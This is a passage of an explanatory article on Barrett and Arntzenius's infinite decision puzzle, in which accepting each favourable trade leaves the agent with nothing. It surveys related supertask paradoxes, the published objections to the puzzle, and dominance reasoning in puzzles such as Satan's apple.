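# Barrett and Arntzenius's infinite decision puzzle: favourable trades that end in nothing

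## What is the puzzle, and how does the money disappear?

The infinite decision puzzle is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among options. In their 1999 paper *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Jeffrey Barrett and Frank Arntzenius described an agent who faces the same kind of choice between two options infinitely many times. An agent who takes the more profitable option every time ends up with no money, while one who takes the less profitable option every time ends up with infinitely many dollars. They concluded that it is not necessarily rational to choose the most profitable option in every transaction.

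The story starts with an infinite stack of dollar bills. The bills carry the serial numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with bill 1 on top, and the agent has no money. At the nth offer he must choose one of these:

1. Option 1: take one bill off the top of the stack.
2. Option 2: take 2^(n+1) bills off the top of the stack, then give up the bill with the smallest serial number among all those he now holds.

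Whoever runs the game destroys the returned bill at once, so it never comes back into play.

Some online copies of these rules have lost a superscript and give the number of bills in option 2 as "2n+1" instead of 2ⁿ⁺¹. The figures in the paper show that n+1 is an exponent. Option 2 returns $3 at the first offer, which is four bills less the one given up. If the number were 2n+1, the agent would receive three bills and keep two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) likewise gives the return at the second offer as $7, or eight bills less one.

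The agent does not know how many offers he will get, but this would not matter if the number were finite. At the nth offer, option 2 nets him 2^(n+1) − 1 dollars and option 1 nets him one dollar, whatever he did earlier. So if the offers stopped after five, or five million, an agent who had always taken option 2 would have the most money possible. But there is no last offer. The first comes half a minute into the game, the second at 3/4 of a minute, the third at 7/8, and the nth at 1 − 1/2^n minutes, so they all fall within the first minute.

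A supertask is an infinite sequence of actions completed in a finite time. J.F. Thomson coined the term in 1954. The oldest example is Zeno's runner, who reaches the end of a track by covering half of it, then half of what remains, and so on. The agent in the puzzle also performs a supertask, but makes a choice at each stage.

In decision theory, a plan specifies what the agent chooses at every offer. "Always option 2" is a plan, and so is "option 2 at the first million offers, option 1 ever after". Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The payoffs in the 1999 story are in dollars, and for most purposes we need only assume that the agent prefers more dollars to fewer.

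### Following the bills

An agent who always takes option 2 draws bills 1 to 4 at the first offer and gives up bill 1, which leaves him with 3 bills. At the second offer he draws eight more, bills 5 to 12, and gives up bill 2, which leaves him with 10. At the third he draws sixteen more, bills 13 to 28, and gives up bill 3, which leaves him with 25, bills 4 to 28. Gwiazda (2012), in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, gives the same holdings of 3, 10 and 25.

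Over the first n offers the agent receives 4 + 8 + ... + 2^(n+1) bills, which add up to 2^(n+2) − 4, and gives up n of them, so he holds 2^(n+2) − n − 4 bills. After ten offers he has $4,082, while an agent who always takes option 1 has $10. After twenty offers he has over four million dollars, and the other agent has $20.

After n offers the agent has lost bills 1 to n and holds every bill from n+1 up to the highest number he has drawn. At the next offer he gives up the lowest-numbered bill he holds, which is bill n+1. So he loses bill n at offer n, for every n. Bill 1 goes at half a minute, bill 2 at 3/4 of a minute, and bill 100 at the hundredth offer, a tiny fraction of a second before the minute is up.

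Suppose he had a bill left at one minute. It would have some serial number, say k. But he gave up bill k at offer k, the bill no longer exists, and no later offer could have restored it. The same is true for every other serial number, so he has no bills. The whole puzzle depends on this bill-by-bill argument.

The agent who always takes option 1 draws bill n at offer n and never has to give anything up, so at one minute he holds the entire stack. The other agent loses bill n for good at that same offer.

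Most plans mix the two options, and the same reasoning applies to them. If the agent takes option 2 only finitely many times, he loses finitely many bills and keeps infinitely many. If he takes it infinitely many times, he ends with nothing, even if he takes option 1 a million times between uses of option 2. This is because any bill he holds has only finitely many bills numbered below it. Each use of option 2 removes the lowest-numbered bill, and new bills always have higher numbers, so every bill eventually becomes the lowest and is removed.

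### Balls in a box

Littlewood gave an earlier version of the argument in *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953), using numbered balls and a box. At one minute to noon, balls 1 to 10 go in and ball 1 comes out. At half a minute to noon, balls 11 to 20 go in and ball 2 comes out. At a quarter of a minute to noon, balls 21 to 30 go in and ball 3 comes out, and so on. Littlewood concluded that the box is empty at noon, because each ball comes out at the operation with the same number. Ball 100, for example, comes out at the 100th operation.

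The problem is now called the Ross–Littlewood paradox, after the probability theorist Sheldon Ross, who worked it out more fully. In *Axioms of Probability*, a chapter of his textbook *A First Course in Probability*, Ross first has the experimenter withdraw ball 10, then ball 20, then ball 30, and so on. Infinitely many balls are in the urn at noon, because the experimenter never withdraws a ball whose number is not a multiple of ten. Ross then has the experimenter withdraw balls 1, 2, 3 and so on instead, and the urn is empty at noon. In both experiments the urn contains 9n balls after the nth step.

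ThatsMaths' *The Ross-Littlewood Paradox* (2020) has a smaller version in which two balls go in at each stage and one comes out. If the first ball of each new pair comes out, the urn after four stages contains balls 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the lowest-numbered ball comes out, it contains balls 5, 6, 7 and 8. The two procedures leave the same number of balls after every stage, but at noon the first leaves all the even-numbered balls in the urn and the second leaves it empty. To know how many balls are in the urn at noon, one therefore has to know which balls were in it before noon, not just how many.

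Ross also asked what happens if the experimenter withdraws a ball at random each time. The chance that ball 1 survives the first n withdrawals is 9/10 × 18/19 × ... × 9n/(9n+1). This product shrinks to zero as n grows, because the sum 1/9 + 1/18 + 1/27 + ... grows without bound. A similar calculation works for every other ball, so the urn is empty at noon with probability 1. Littlewood's result therefore does not depend on always withdrawing the lowest-numbered ball.

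In the 1999 puzzle, however, the agent's holdings grow so fast that if he gave up a random bill each time, he would keep infinitely many with probability 1. Bill 1 would have about a 63 per cent chance of lasting the full minute, and later bills would have a better chance. With Barrett and Arntzenius's original numbers, he ends with nothing because he always has to give up the bill with the smallest serial number.

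### Why this is not a contradiction

The agent's gains don't guarantee that he has any money at one minute, though it is natural to think they do. He gains at least three dollars at every offer, but every offer comes before one minute.

Let N(t) be the number of bills the agent holds at time t. Before one minute, N(t) climbs in ever larger steps and passes every finite bound. At one minute it is zero. There is no contradiction, because N(t) has only one value at each time. The objection assumes that N is continuous at one minute, so that its value there must be the one it was approaching. Many functions are discontinuous. For example, the function that equals 1/(1 − t) when t is less than 1, and 0 when t is 1, is well defined.

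The same point can be made by giving each bill an entry of 1 while the agent holds it and 0 while he does not. The entry for bill k is 0 from offer k onwards, so its limit as the minute runs out is 0, and the sum of these limits over all the bills is also 0. The holding N(t) is the sum of all the entries at time t, and the limit of that sum is infinite. The two calculations would have to agree if there were finitely many bills, but they can differ here because, until the minute ends, the agent holds a growing number of bills that he has yet to lose.

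One still has to choose what to treat as continuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Earman and John Norton with making this choice explicit for the balls: either each ball moves along a continuous path through space and time, or the number of balls in the jar changes continuously, but not both. The jar could hold infinitely many balls at the end only if the balls already removed jumped back into it at the final instant. LSE's lecture notes *Supertasks* consider this possibility and call it the less physically plausible of the two. The same objection applies at least as strongly to the bills, since the returned bills no longer exist. Some philosophers doubt that the story fixes any final state, and Gwiazda denies that anyone could complete infinitely many tasks. If destroyed bills stay destroyed and the minute does end, the agent has nothing.

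### From a box to a bargain

In Littlewood's problem, balls go in and out according to a fixed rule, and nobody makes a decision or cares how many are left. Barrett and Arntzenius turned the rule into an option that the agent may refuse, and gave him a reason to accept it every time. He ends up with no money through his own choices, each of which looked good when he made it.

Barrett and Arntzenius also describe a rival who takes the worse option, a single dollar, at every offer and ends up with the whole stack. He faces the same stack, the same number of offers and the same timing as the agent who ends up with nothing, so the loss is not a misfortune that would befall anyone who played the infinite game.

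The puzzle does not need the doubling in the 1999 rules, which makes option 2 look far better than option 1. Barrett and Arntzenius simplified the story in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002). According to García Fronti's *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (2008), the agent in the new version either takes the top bill or takes the top three and returns the lowest-numbered bill he holds to the bank. Option 2 now earns only $2, compared with $1 for option 1.

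*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) changes the currency and the alternative to accepting an offer. In its version, "Rouble trouble", a man pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for the right to receive infinitely many offers between 12:00 and 1:00. Each offer gives him ten roubles on condition that he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. He may decline any offer, in which case nothing happens.

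| Version | If the agent accepts the larger sum | Alternative at each offer | Held after accepting n times in a row | Held after n alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bills | 2^(n+1) bills in at offer n, lowest out | One bill | 2^(n+2) − n − 4 | n |
| Simplified bills | Three bills in, lowest out | One bill | 2n | n |
| Roubles | Ten roubles in, lowest out | Decline | 9n | 0 |

In all three versions, the agent who accepts every time loses bill or rouble number n at offer n and finishes with nothing. With either set of bills, he could have had the whole stack by always taking option 1. With the roubles, declining every offer earns him nothing, but accepting a finite number k of offers leaves him with 9k roubles. The agent in the 1999 version starts and ends with nothing, while the man in Russia ends a million dollars poorer because of the fee. When he objects that his pile had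 been growing the whole time, a bank official agrees and adds that "some functions are not continuous".

García Fronti describes a variant of the simplified story in which no outcome is infinitely valuable, because each additional bill has positive but decreasing utility and the total stays finite. If the first bill the agent holds adds 1/2 to his utility, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the entire stack has utility 1 and an empty pocket has utility 0. Giving up one bill for three is still the better choice at every offer, and the agent who always does so still ends with 0.

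## Does the agent really end with nothing?

*Theory and Decision*, which had published the puzzle, printed two objections to it in 2000. One was Myron Pulier's two-page *A Flawed Infinite Decision Puzzle*. Its one-sentence abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, states that the puzzle rests on "incorrect mathematics". According to García Fronti, Pulier objected that the infinite sum of the agent's gains is not well defined and that the supertask is therefore impossible.

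The bill-by-bill argument doesn't require adding up the agent's gains, which in the three-bill version are 2 + 2 + 2 + ... and have no finite sum. Barrett and Arntzenius answered both critics in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling*, attributing the objections to misunderstandings of the puzzle and of supertasks in general. According to García Fronti, they replied to Pulier that the puzzle concerns the individual bills the agent holds and has nothing to do with summing his wealth.

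In Barrett and Arntzenius's variant with finite total utility, successive bills are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent who always takes three bills and returns one has 2n bills after n offers, and so a utility of 1 − 1/4ⁿ. His successive gains are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, which add up to exactly 1, yet he ends with a utility of 0. So even when the gains have a well-defined sum, that sum is not what the agent has at the end.

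Mark Machina's objection, in *Barrett and Arntzenius's Infinite Decision Puzzle* (2000), is harder to answer. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Machina traced the paradox to the "indeterminacy" of a setting with infinitely many periods in a minute. He offered one version in which wealth stays constant and another in which nobody decides anything. If the paradox remains in both versions, then neither growing wealth nor choice can be its source.

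An agent could end with nothing even if his wealth stayed constant until the end. Suppose he starts with bill 1, and at offer n he swaps bill n for bill n+1, after which the bank destroys bill n. He has exactly one dollar at every moment before the minute is up. But he gives up each bill at some offer, so by the bill-by-bill argument he ends with none. Littlewood's balls already come close to a version without decisions.

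García Fronti summarises Machina as concluding that the supertask is not even conceptually possible, because the state at one minute is not well defined. This conflates the claim that the story does not fix the final state with the claim that its events could not happen. The first claim does not imply the second, since a story can leave its ending open without contradicting itself.

### What holds at every step

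The standard defence of this last point is older than the puzzle. J.F. Thomson imagined a lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off, and off if it is on. Someone presses the button after one minute, then again after another half minute, halving the wait each time, so that they press it infinitely many times in two minutes. Thomson argued that the lamp could not then be on, since each time it went on it later went off, and could not be off, since each time it went off it later went on. He concluded that supertasks are impossible.

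In *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, Benacerraf (1962) replied with two characters, Aladdin and Bernard, who press their buttons in exactly the same way. At two minutes Aladdin's lamp is on and Bernard's is off. Neither story is contradictory, because Thomson's instructions cover only the instants before two minutes. Benacerraf compared the lamp to a classification of numbers in which 1/2 is "foul", 1/4 is "fair", 1/8 is foul, and so on. This classification does not determine whether 0, the limit of the sequence, is fair or foul.

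Benacerraf also warned against assuming that whatever is true of every partial sum is true of the whole. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supertasks gives a simple example. The numbers 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on are all less than 1/3, but their limit is 1/3. Similarly, the agent is richer after each offer than before it, but it does not follow that he is rich after all of them.

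García Fronti uses Benacerraf to dismiss both Pulier and Machina. This works against Pulier but only partly against Machina, because Benacerraf's point applies to the claim that the agent ends with nothing as much as to the claim that he ends with bills. García Fronti writes that the final state cannot be a logical consequence of earlier events, which is most of what Machina needed for his charge of indeterminacy. The agent lacks bill 37 at offer 37 and at every later offer, but it does not follow by logic alone that he lacks it at one minute.

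The older encyclopedia entry supplies the missing premise that material bodies move along continuous paths, so a body's position at any instant is the limit of its positions just before. This is a very plausible claim about the physical world. In the 1999 version, where the bank destroys the returned bills, the corresponding premise is that a destroyed bill stays destroyed.

Continuity does not settle the outcome of every supertask. The philosopher Max Black invented a machine that moves a marble back and forth between two trays, faster and faster, infinitely many times. The marble's position approaches no limit, so continuity does not determine which tray it ends in. John Norton explains in his course notes on supertasks that we normally take a marble to be wherever the latest move put it, but this sequence has no last move.

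Each bill, though, has a last offer that moves it. In the three-bill version, bill 37 goes to the agent at offer 13, goes back at offer 37, and doesn't move again, so at one minute it is where offer 37 left it. Only the pile as a whole keeps changing right up to the end. This seems a good answer to Machina, at least for bills. The final state follows from logic together with the assumption that things stay where they were left, though not from logic alone.

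According to García Fronti, Barrett and Arntzenius's 2002 reply gave every bill a path from the bank to the agent and back, and used these paths to determine the final state. They also addressed the worry that moving infinitely many bills in a minute might seem to need infinite energy. In their variant, the bills lie ever closer to the boundary between the bank and the agent, so the total energy stays finite.

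A finite amount of energy can be enough for all these trips. Suppose bill k never lies more than 1/4ᵏ metres from the boundary. Its trip back at offer k covers at most 2/4ᵏ metres, and there is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of a minute before the next offer. The speed it needs therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/2ᵏ, and its energy, which depends on the square of the speed, in proportion to 1/4ᵏ. The sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... is 1/3, so the total energy needed for the returns is finite. The outward trips allow at least as much time and need no more energy. García Fronti notes that the variant assumes there is no minimum energy for a single transaction.

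Some philosophers still doubt that the urn ends up empty in the ball puzzle, which raises the same issue. Gwiazda quotes Michael Clark, who holds that the state at the limit "is not determined", and Jean Paul van Bendegem, who thinks the whole procedure is as impossible as Thomson's lamp. Victor Allis and Teunis Koetsier appealed to continuous paths to defend the view that the urn ends up empty.

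### Which bills, and not just how many

The reply to Machina depends on being able to track each bill. In *Infinite Exchange Problems*, Scott and Scott (2004) classified such puzzles by whether this is possible and by cardinality, the size of a set. Two infinite sets have the same cardinality if their members can be paired off with none left over. According to García Fronti, Scott and Scott held that equal cardinality is necessary but not sufficient for two infinite sets of bills to be the same set, because one must also be able to track the bills from one set to the other.

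A small change to the three-bill version shows why. Suppose the agent still takes three bills at each offer but returns the highest-numbered of the new ones. He gives back bills 3, 6, 9 and so on, and keeps 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and so on for good. After n offers he has 2n bills, as many as the agent who returns the lowest-numbered bill each time. At one minute he has infinitely many, while the other agent has none.

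Cardinality doesn't distinguish these two agents. Each has received infinitely many bills and returned infinitely many, and in both cases we can pair off the bills received with the bills returned. For the first agent we pair bill k with bill k, and for the second we pair bill k with bill 3k. But only the first agent has returned every bill he received.

The agent can also end with any number of dollars between zero and infinity. If he keeps bill 1 and always returns the lowest-numbered of the others, he ends with one dollar. If he sets seven bills aside once he has them, and then always returns the lowest-numbered of the rest, he ends with seven. In all these cases he has $2 after the first offer, $4 after the second and $6 after the third, so the sequence of counts is compatible with any final number.

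Now suppose the agent has a bank balance instead of bills. At each offer the bank credits $3 to the account and debits $1, so the balance goes 2, 4, 6, 8, as before. If an accountant treats each debit as removing the oldest dollar, every dollar is gone by the end of the minute, but if he treats it as removing the newest, infinitely many remain. The ledger entries are the same under both conventions, and the account contains no particular dollars that could make one convention right and the other wrong.

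So Machina is right that the outcome is indeterminate for money in this form, which is the form most money takes. One could stipulate a rule for the balance at one minute, but the rule would not follow from the trades. García Fronti draws a similar conclusion about a world governed by quantum mechanics. If nobody could track individual bills there, one could speak only of their number rising and falling, and the agent might well end with infinitely many. The agent's loss in the puzzle therefore depends on the bills having identities of their own.

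### Could anyone complete the offers?

Everything so far assumes that the agent can get through all the offers. Gwiazda argues that he can't. His example is a supply of tennis balls, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which someone tries to burn one at a time within a minute. The argument has five steps:

1. To complete infinitely many tasks, one has to bring the number of remaining tasks down to zero.
2. Someone who does tasks one at a time can get to zero only from one, because doing a task when more than one remains always leaves something to do.
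3. With infinitely many tasks, there is never a moment at which exactly one remains.
4. By steps 2 and 3, there is never a moment at which none remain.
5. By steps 1 and 4, nobody can complete infinitely many tasks.

Gwiazda anticipates the reply that step 2 fails in infinite cases. This begs the question, he says, because it assumes that supertasks are possible. He admits that he finds the usual account, in which every ball burns at some time before the minute is up, appealing, but insists that a defender must find the flaw in the argument and not just repeat that account.

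The flaw seems to lie in an ambiguity in step 2. If a particular task leaves nothing to do, then exactly one task remained before it, whether the tasks are finite or infinite in number. But step 4 depends on the stronger claim that some particular task must leave nothing to do. Gwiazda credits Leo Groarke with stating a principle of this kind in 1982, that a sequence of acts completes a task only if one of the acts in it does so. A defender of supertasks has no reason to accept this principle, because a sequence without a last member contains no such act.

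The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related reply that distinguishes two meanings of "complete". Completing a task may mean performing its final action or carrying out every step. For finite tasks the two meanings are equivalent. The agent in the puzzle cannot perform a final action, but this does not show that he misses any of the offers.

Step 2 is easier to assess with a more familiar example than burning infinitely many balls. Norton works through the case of a ball that, in the idealised mechanics of textbooks, loses half its speed at each bounce. If the first bounce takes one second, the next takes half a second, the one after that a quarter, and so on. The times add up to two seconds, after which the ball is at rest. The number of bounces remaining is infinite at every instant before then and zero at two seconds, so it is never one.

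Gwiazda could object that a bounce is not a task, but step 2 is supposed to follow from how numbers decrease when things are removed one at a time, and bounces also happen one at a time. He could also object that no real ball bounces infinitely often. That is surely right, but his conclusion was that supertasks are logically impossible. The bouncing ball shows that one can deny the strong form of step 2 without contradiction, though it doesn't prove that an agent could accept infinitely many offers.

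Gwiazda's second argument compares hardworking Hans with lazy Lori. Hans burns his balls in order. Lori has her own set, and she burns a ball only when her remaining task no longer has the same order structure as his. After any finite number of burnings, Hans still has an endless list of balls with a first, a second, a third and so on. Lori's list has the same structure, so she never burns anything. Yet on the usual view Hans ends with no balls and Lori with all of them. Gwiazda asks where she went wrong.

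Lori compared the structure of her list and Hans's when she should have compared which balls were on them, the same mistake as counting bills without reading their serial numbers. Her list always starts at ball 1. Hans's starts at ball 11 after ten burnings and at ball 1,001 after a thousand. His list keeps its structure, but every ball eventually drops off it.

If Gwiazda were right, there would be no state after infinitely many offers. He therefore proposes to compare the plans by what the agent's money "tends to", using the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite ones. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers, and one hyperreal is larger than another if its sequence is larger at enough stages. In the 1999 version, the money of an agent who always takes option 1 tends to the number given by 1, 2, 3, ..., and that of an agent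 who always takes option 2 tends to the number given by 3, 10, 25, .... Both are infinite, but option 2 is ahead at every stage, so its number is larger. Gwiazda concludes that option 2 is the rational choice, and says he knows of nobody who had argued for this before.

The method gives less clear answers elsewhere. Gwiazda compares an agent whose money runs 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, ... with another whose money runs 3, 3, 7, 7, 11, 11, .... The second agent is ahead at odd stages and the first at even stages. Which of them has the larger hyperreal depends on the choice of ultrafilter, a mathematical device that selects which infinite sets of stages count as "enough". An ultrafilter may select either the odd stages or the even ones. Gwiazda calls this arbitrariness a good feature, because it always yields a verdict. It is hard to see why an agent should care about a verdict that a different ultrafilter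 would reverse.

Hyperreal values also don't depend on serial numbers. The agent who returns the lowest-numbered bill and the agent who returns the highest-numbered new one get the same value, because both have 2, 4, 6, ... dollars after successive offers. That is reasonable if nobody ever reaches one minute having completed all the offers, but if somebody does, it leaves out the only difference between the two agents. So the case for option 2 depends on the five-step argument, and the hyperreals add no independent support.

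In a later paper, *Two concepts of completing an infinite number of tasks*, Gwiazda narrows his impossibility claim to tasks that come in the order first, second, third and so on, with no last one. He thinks it is logically possible to complete an infinite number of equally long tasks, each taking an infinitesimal time, if that number is an infinite hyperreal whole number. Such a series has a last task, and the number of tasks remaining does go from one to zero. But the agent in the puzzle has no last offer, so this possibility doesn't apply to him.

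### Should decision theory leave infinite cases out?

One might accept that the agent ends with nothing and still deny that this matters. The economist John Quiggin took roughly this view in *Paradoxes and infinity*, which he posted on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q (2004). He proposed as a general principle that, in models of human decisions, a problem is posed incorrectly if a result holds for every finite n but is strictly reversed in the infinite case.

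Quiggin has no objection to a sequence of numbers that stays below 1 at every finite stage and equals 1 in the limit. In a strict reversal, the limit would be above 1. The infinite decision puzzle is a clear case of strict reversal, because always taking option 2 beats always taking option 1 for every finite number of offers, but loses to it when the number of offers is infinite.

Quiggin's reason is that we are finite creatures in a finite universe. He argues that we use infinite sets in our models because they are more convenient than enormous finite bounds, so a result that appears only at infinity comes from that convenience and has no bearing on our choices. A commenter called Anarch objected that some of these paradoxes need only finite quantities with no upper limit, such as the time an atomic nucleus may take to decay. Quiggin's argument would then seem to depend on every measurable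 quantity having an absolute bound, which is a substantial claim about physics.

Instead of a ban, another commenter, Bill Carone, suggested always treating an infinite case as the limit of finite ones, stating which limit is meant, and taking it only at the end of the argument. For the bills, this means comparing the options over n offers and then letting n grow, and option 2 comes out better. This is sound advice for someone who faces a large but unknown number of offers, but it doesn't address the situation of the agent in the story, who gets infinitely many.

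Quiggin was responding to Arntzenius and colleagues, who had considered and rejected such restrictions. The options were to forbid problems with infinitely many options, require an upper bound on utility, or disregard agents who spread their beliefs over infinitely many possibilities. Arntzenius and colleagues call this a "craven line of retreat", to be kept as a last resort. The restrictions seem ad hoc to them and would not explain what the various infinite puzzles have in common. Bounding utility would not solve this puzzle anyway, since the agent in the finite-utility variant still goes from almost 1 to 0.

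Their puzzle "Trumped", adapted from one by Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), does not require infinitely many decisions within a minute. A fictional Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, where God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he may spend the following two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, as he is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts this offer and the same offer every evening after that.

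A day in Heaven counts as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. If Donald takes n deals and then stops, he spends n days in Hell followed by 2n days in Heaven, for a total of n. Each further deal raises this total by 1. But if he never stops, he never gets the days in Heaven he has earned, and spends every day in Hell. He would have been better off every day if he had refused the first deal and stayed in Purgatory.

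The deals here come a day apart, so no one has to perform infinitely many actions in a finite time, and there is no final instant whose state could be undetermined. Gwiazda extends his argument to infinitely many tasks in an infinite time, but this doesn't help Donald, who doesn't need to finish anything to be in Hell each day. The result also doesn't depend on tracking bills or on continuous paths. It does require an endless life, so Quiggin could still refuse to draw lessons from it for mortals.

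What Donald should do instead depends on details that Arntzenius and colleagues deliberately left out of the story, such as whether God would make another offer after a refusal and whether Donald knows in advance which offers he will get.

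## Where does the agent's reasoning go wrong?

The agent in the 1999 puzzle judges each offer by what it adds to his pile at that moment. But what he has at the end depends on his whole plan, so it helps to compare plans before looking at single offers.

Suppose the agent is sure that the offers will never stop. Option 2 then only loses him bills, so the best plan is always to take option 1, which gives him every bill that any other plan would. Some other plans are equally good if he cares only about the number of bills, because the stack is still infinite without its first million bills.

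Suppose the agent has settled all his other choices and only offer 5 is open. Option 2 nets $63 there and option 1 nets $1, but the extra $62 makes no difference to how much he ends with. If he takes option 2 at infinitely many other offers, he ends with nothing, and if he takes it at only finitely many, he ends with infinitely many bills. Option 2 is more profitable only in games that stop, so an agent who knows that the game is endless has no reason to take it at any offer.

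With the roubles, by contrast, accepting an offer can help. One more acceptance earns the man nine roubles if he accepts finitely many others, and makes no difference if he accepts infinitely many, so accepting weakly dominates declining. But there is no best plan. At thirty roubles to the dollar, for example, 3,333,334 acceptances would recover the million-dollar fee, and 3,333,335 would earn him nine roubles more.

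Arntzenius and colleagues say the man goes wrong because he doesn't consider which later offers he will accept. The Bank's first offer is worth nine roubles on its own, but nothing if he also accepts infinitely many later offers, because he then burns every rouble he receives.

The same advice can save Donald in Purgatory if we fill in the missing details. Suppose he knows that a refusal ends the deals for good and foresees that he would accept every later deal. He should then refuse tonight's, because refusing gets him the days in Heaven he has already earned, while accepting leads to Hell forever. A single refusal wouldn't save the man with the roubles, who can decline one offer and still accept infinitely many others.

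Arntzenius and colleagues think this diagnosis resolves the two stories as told but don't find it satisfying, because an agent can take full account of his later choices and still end in disaster.

### When the number of offers is unknown

Barrett and Arntzenius's agent has a real reason to take option 2, because he doesn't know how many offers he will get and the one in front of him may be the last. A worked example, which is not one of the published versions, illustrates the effect.

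Suppose the offers have a 1/2 probability of never stopping and a 1/2^(N+1) probability of stopping after offer N, so 1/4 after the first, 1/8 after the second, and so on. Suppose also that k bills have utility 1 − 1/2^k and infinitely many bills have utility 1. Because utility has an upper limit, no plan has infinite expected utility, which would make plans difficult to compare.

An agent who always takes option 1 gets utility 1 if the offers never stop. If they stop after offer N, he has N bills and falls short of 1 by 1/2^N. Weighted by their probabilities, these shortfalls are 1/8, 1/32, 1/128 and so on, which add up to 1/6, so the plan is worth 5/6. If he takes option 2 at the first offer and option 1 afterwards, he has two more bills than under the first plan, whenever the offers stop. This divides the total shortfall by four, to 1/24, so the plan is worth 23/24.

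| Plan | Bills if the offers stop after offer N | Bills if they never stop | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 | N | All | 0.83333 |
| Option 2 once, then option 1 | N + 2 | All but bill 1 | 0.95833 |
| Option 2 twice, then option 1 | 3 if N = 1, otherwise N + 8 | All but bills 1 and 2 | 0.96859 |
| Option 2 three times, then option 1 | 3 if N = 1, 10 if N = 2, otherwise N + 22 | All but bills 1 to 3 | 0.96863 |
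| Always option 2 | 2^(N+2) − N − 4 | None | 0.46863 |

As the agent takes option 2 more times at the start, his expected utility rises towards a bound of about 0.96863. Taking it three times brings his expected utility within a billionth of that bound. Always taking option 2 gives an expected utility exactly 1/2 below the bound, because he then ends with nothing if the game is endless, which has probability 1/2.

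No single choice causes this drop. Suppose the agent's plan has option 1 at offer n, and he changes only that choice to option 2. If the offers stop before offer n, nothing changes. If they stop at offer n or later, he has 2^(n+1) − 2 more bills. If they never stop, his utility stays the same, because one more use of option 2 can't turn a finite number of uses into an infinite one. So the switch raises his expected utility whatever the rest of the plan is, yet switching at every offer is worse than never switching. "Always option 2" is the only plan he can't improve by changing one choice, and it is worth little more than half as much as "always option 1".

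What the agent learns during the game doesn't solve the problem either. If he reaches the tenth offer, he should be 99.8 per cent sure that the game is endless. But option 2 is still better if the game will end, which has a 0.2 per cent chance, and as long as he holds his other choices fixed, the endless case gives him no reason to reject it.

### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues gave a puzzle with this structure that involves no chance. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. The only penalty is that she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Either way, she eats what she has taken. She most wants to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

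Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a numerical version of the story. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The utility of eating a piece equals its size, and expulsion has utility −10. Taking no pieces is worth 0, taking the first ten is worth about 0.999, and taking all of them is worth −9. Taking only the even-numbered pieces is worse still, at about −9.67, because Eve is still expelled but has eaten only a third of the apple.

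Satan tells Eve to think about one piece at a time. If she takes finitely many other pieces, piece 1 gives her more apple without forcing her to leave. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra apple. Piece 1 adds 1/2 to her utility in both cases, so taking it strictly dominates refusing it. The same goes for every other piece, so Eve takes them all.

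The penalty of 10 doesn't belong to any single piece of the apple. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, uses this to separate the apple from cases in which maximising at each step seems safe. On his principle, an agent should maximise utility at every step if, among other conditions, the choices are independent of one another and the overall outcome is the sum of their separate outcomes. Eve's outcome is not such a sum, and neither are the final holdings of the agent with the bills. Pruss says that a paradox of his own about unbounded expected utility is a counterexample to the principle, and that the principle is complex enough to seem ad hoc.

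### Deciding all at once

Suppose first that Eve has to choose a complete plan in a single decision. Satan infers that the plan must include piece 1, because taking piece 1 dominates refusing it. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this inference and use an example about clothes to explain its appeal.

Someone is choosing a party outfit from finitely many shoes, socks, trousers and so on. Whatever else he wears, his green trousers go better with it than any other pair, so he should choose an outfit that includes them. With finitely many outfits, at least one must be the best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, because swapping them into an outfit without them would improve it.

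The argument works only if there is a best option, and Eve has no best plan. She can improve any plan with finitely many pieces by adding another, and any plan with infinitely many is worse than taking nothing. The fact that each piece improves a plan shows only that plans without it are not the best. This gives her no reason to choose a plan with it, since no plan is best. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require an agent to choose dominant options.

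This seems right for the single big decision. If Eve had to follow dominance for each piece, she would choose a plan worth −9 when she could have had 0 by leaving the apple alone.

It remains unclear which plan she should choose. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest taking some very large finite number of pieces, which brings her close to the upper bound on her utility. Meacham similarly proposes that when no act is best, decision theory permits any act within some tiny margin of the bound. In the example with the bills, three uses of option 2 would meet almost any such standard.

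There is no upper limit on the roubles the man could get, so no number of acceptances brings him close to a maximum. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan and each extra year is worth as much as the last. They think one can only rank the choices. Two years is better than one, and three is better than two, but no particular number is the one to ask for. Any threshold for a good enough choice would be arbitrary.

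### Deciding one piece at a time

In the sequential version, Satan offers Eve the pieces one after another, faster and faster, and she decides on each as it comes. What she should do depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones.

If the agent can bind herself, she might commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, leaving her no further decisions to make. This puts her in much the same position as if she were choosing everything at once, in that no commitment is the best but many are very good.

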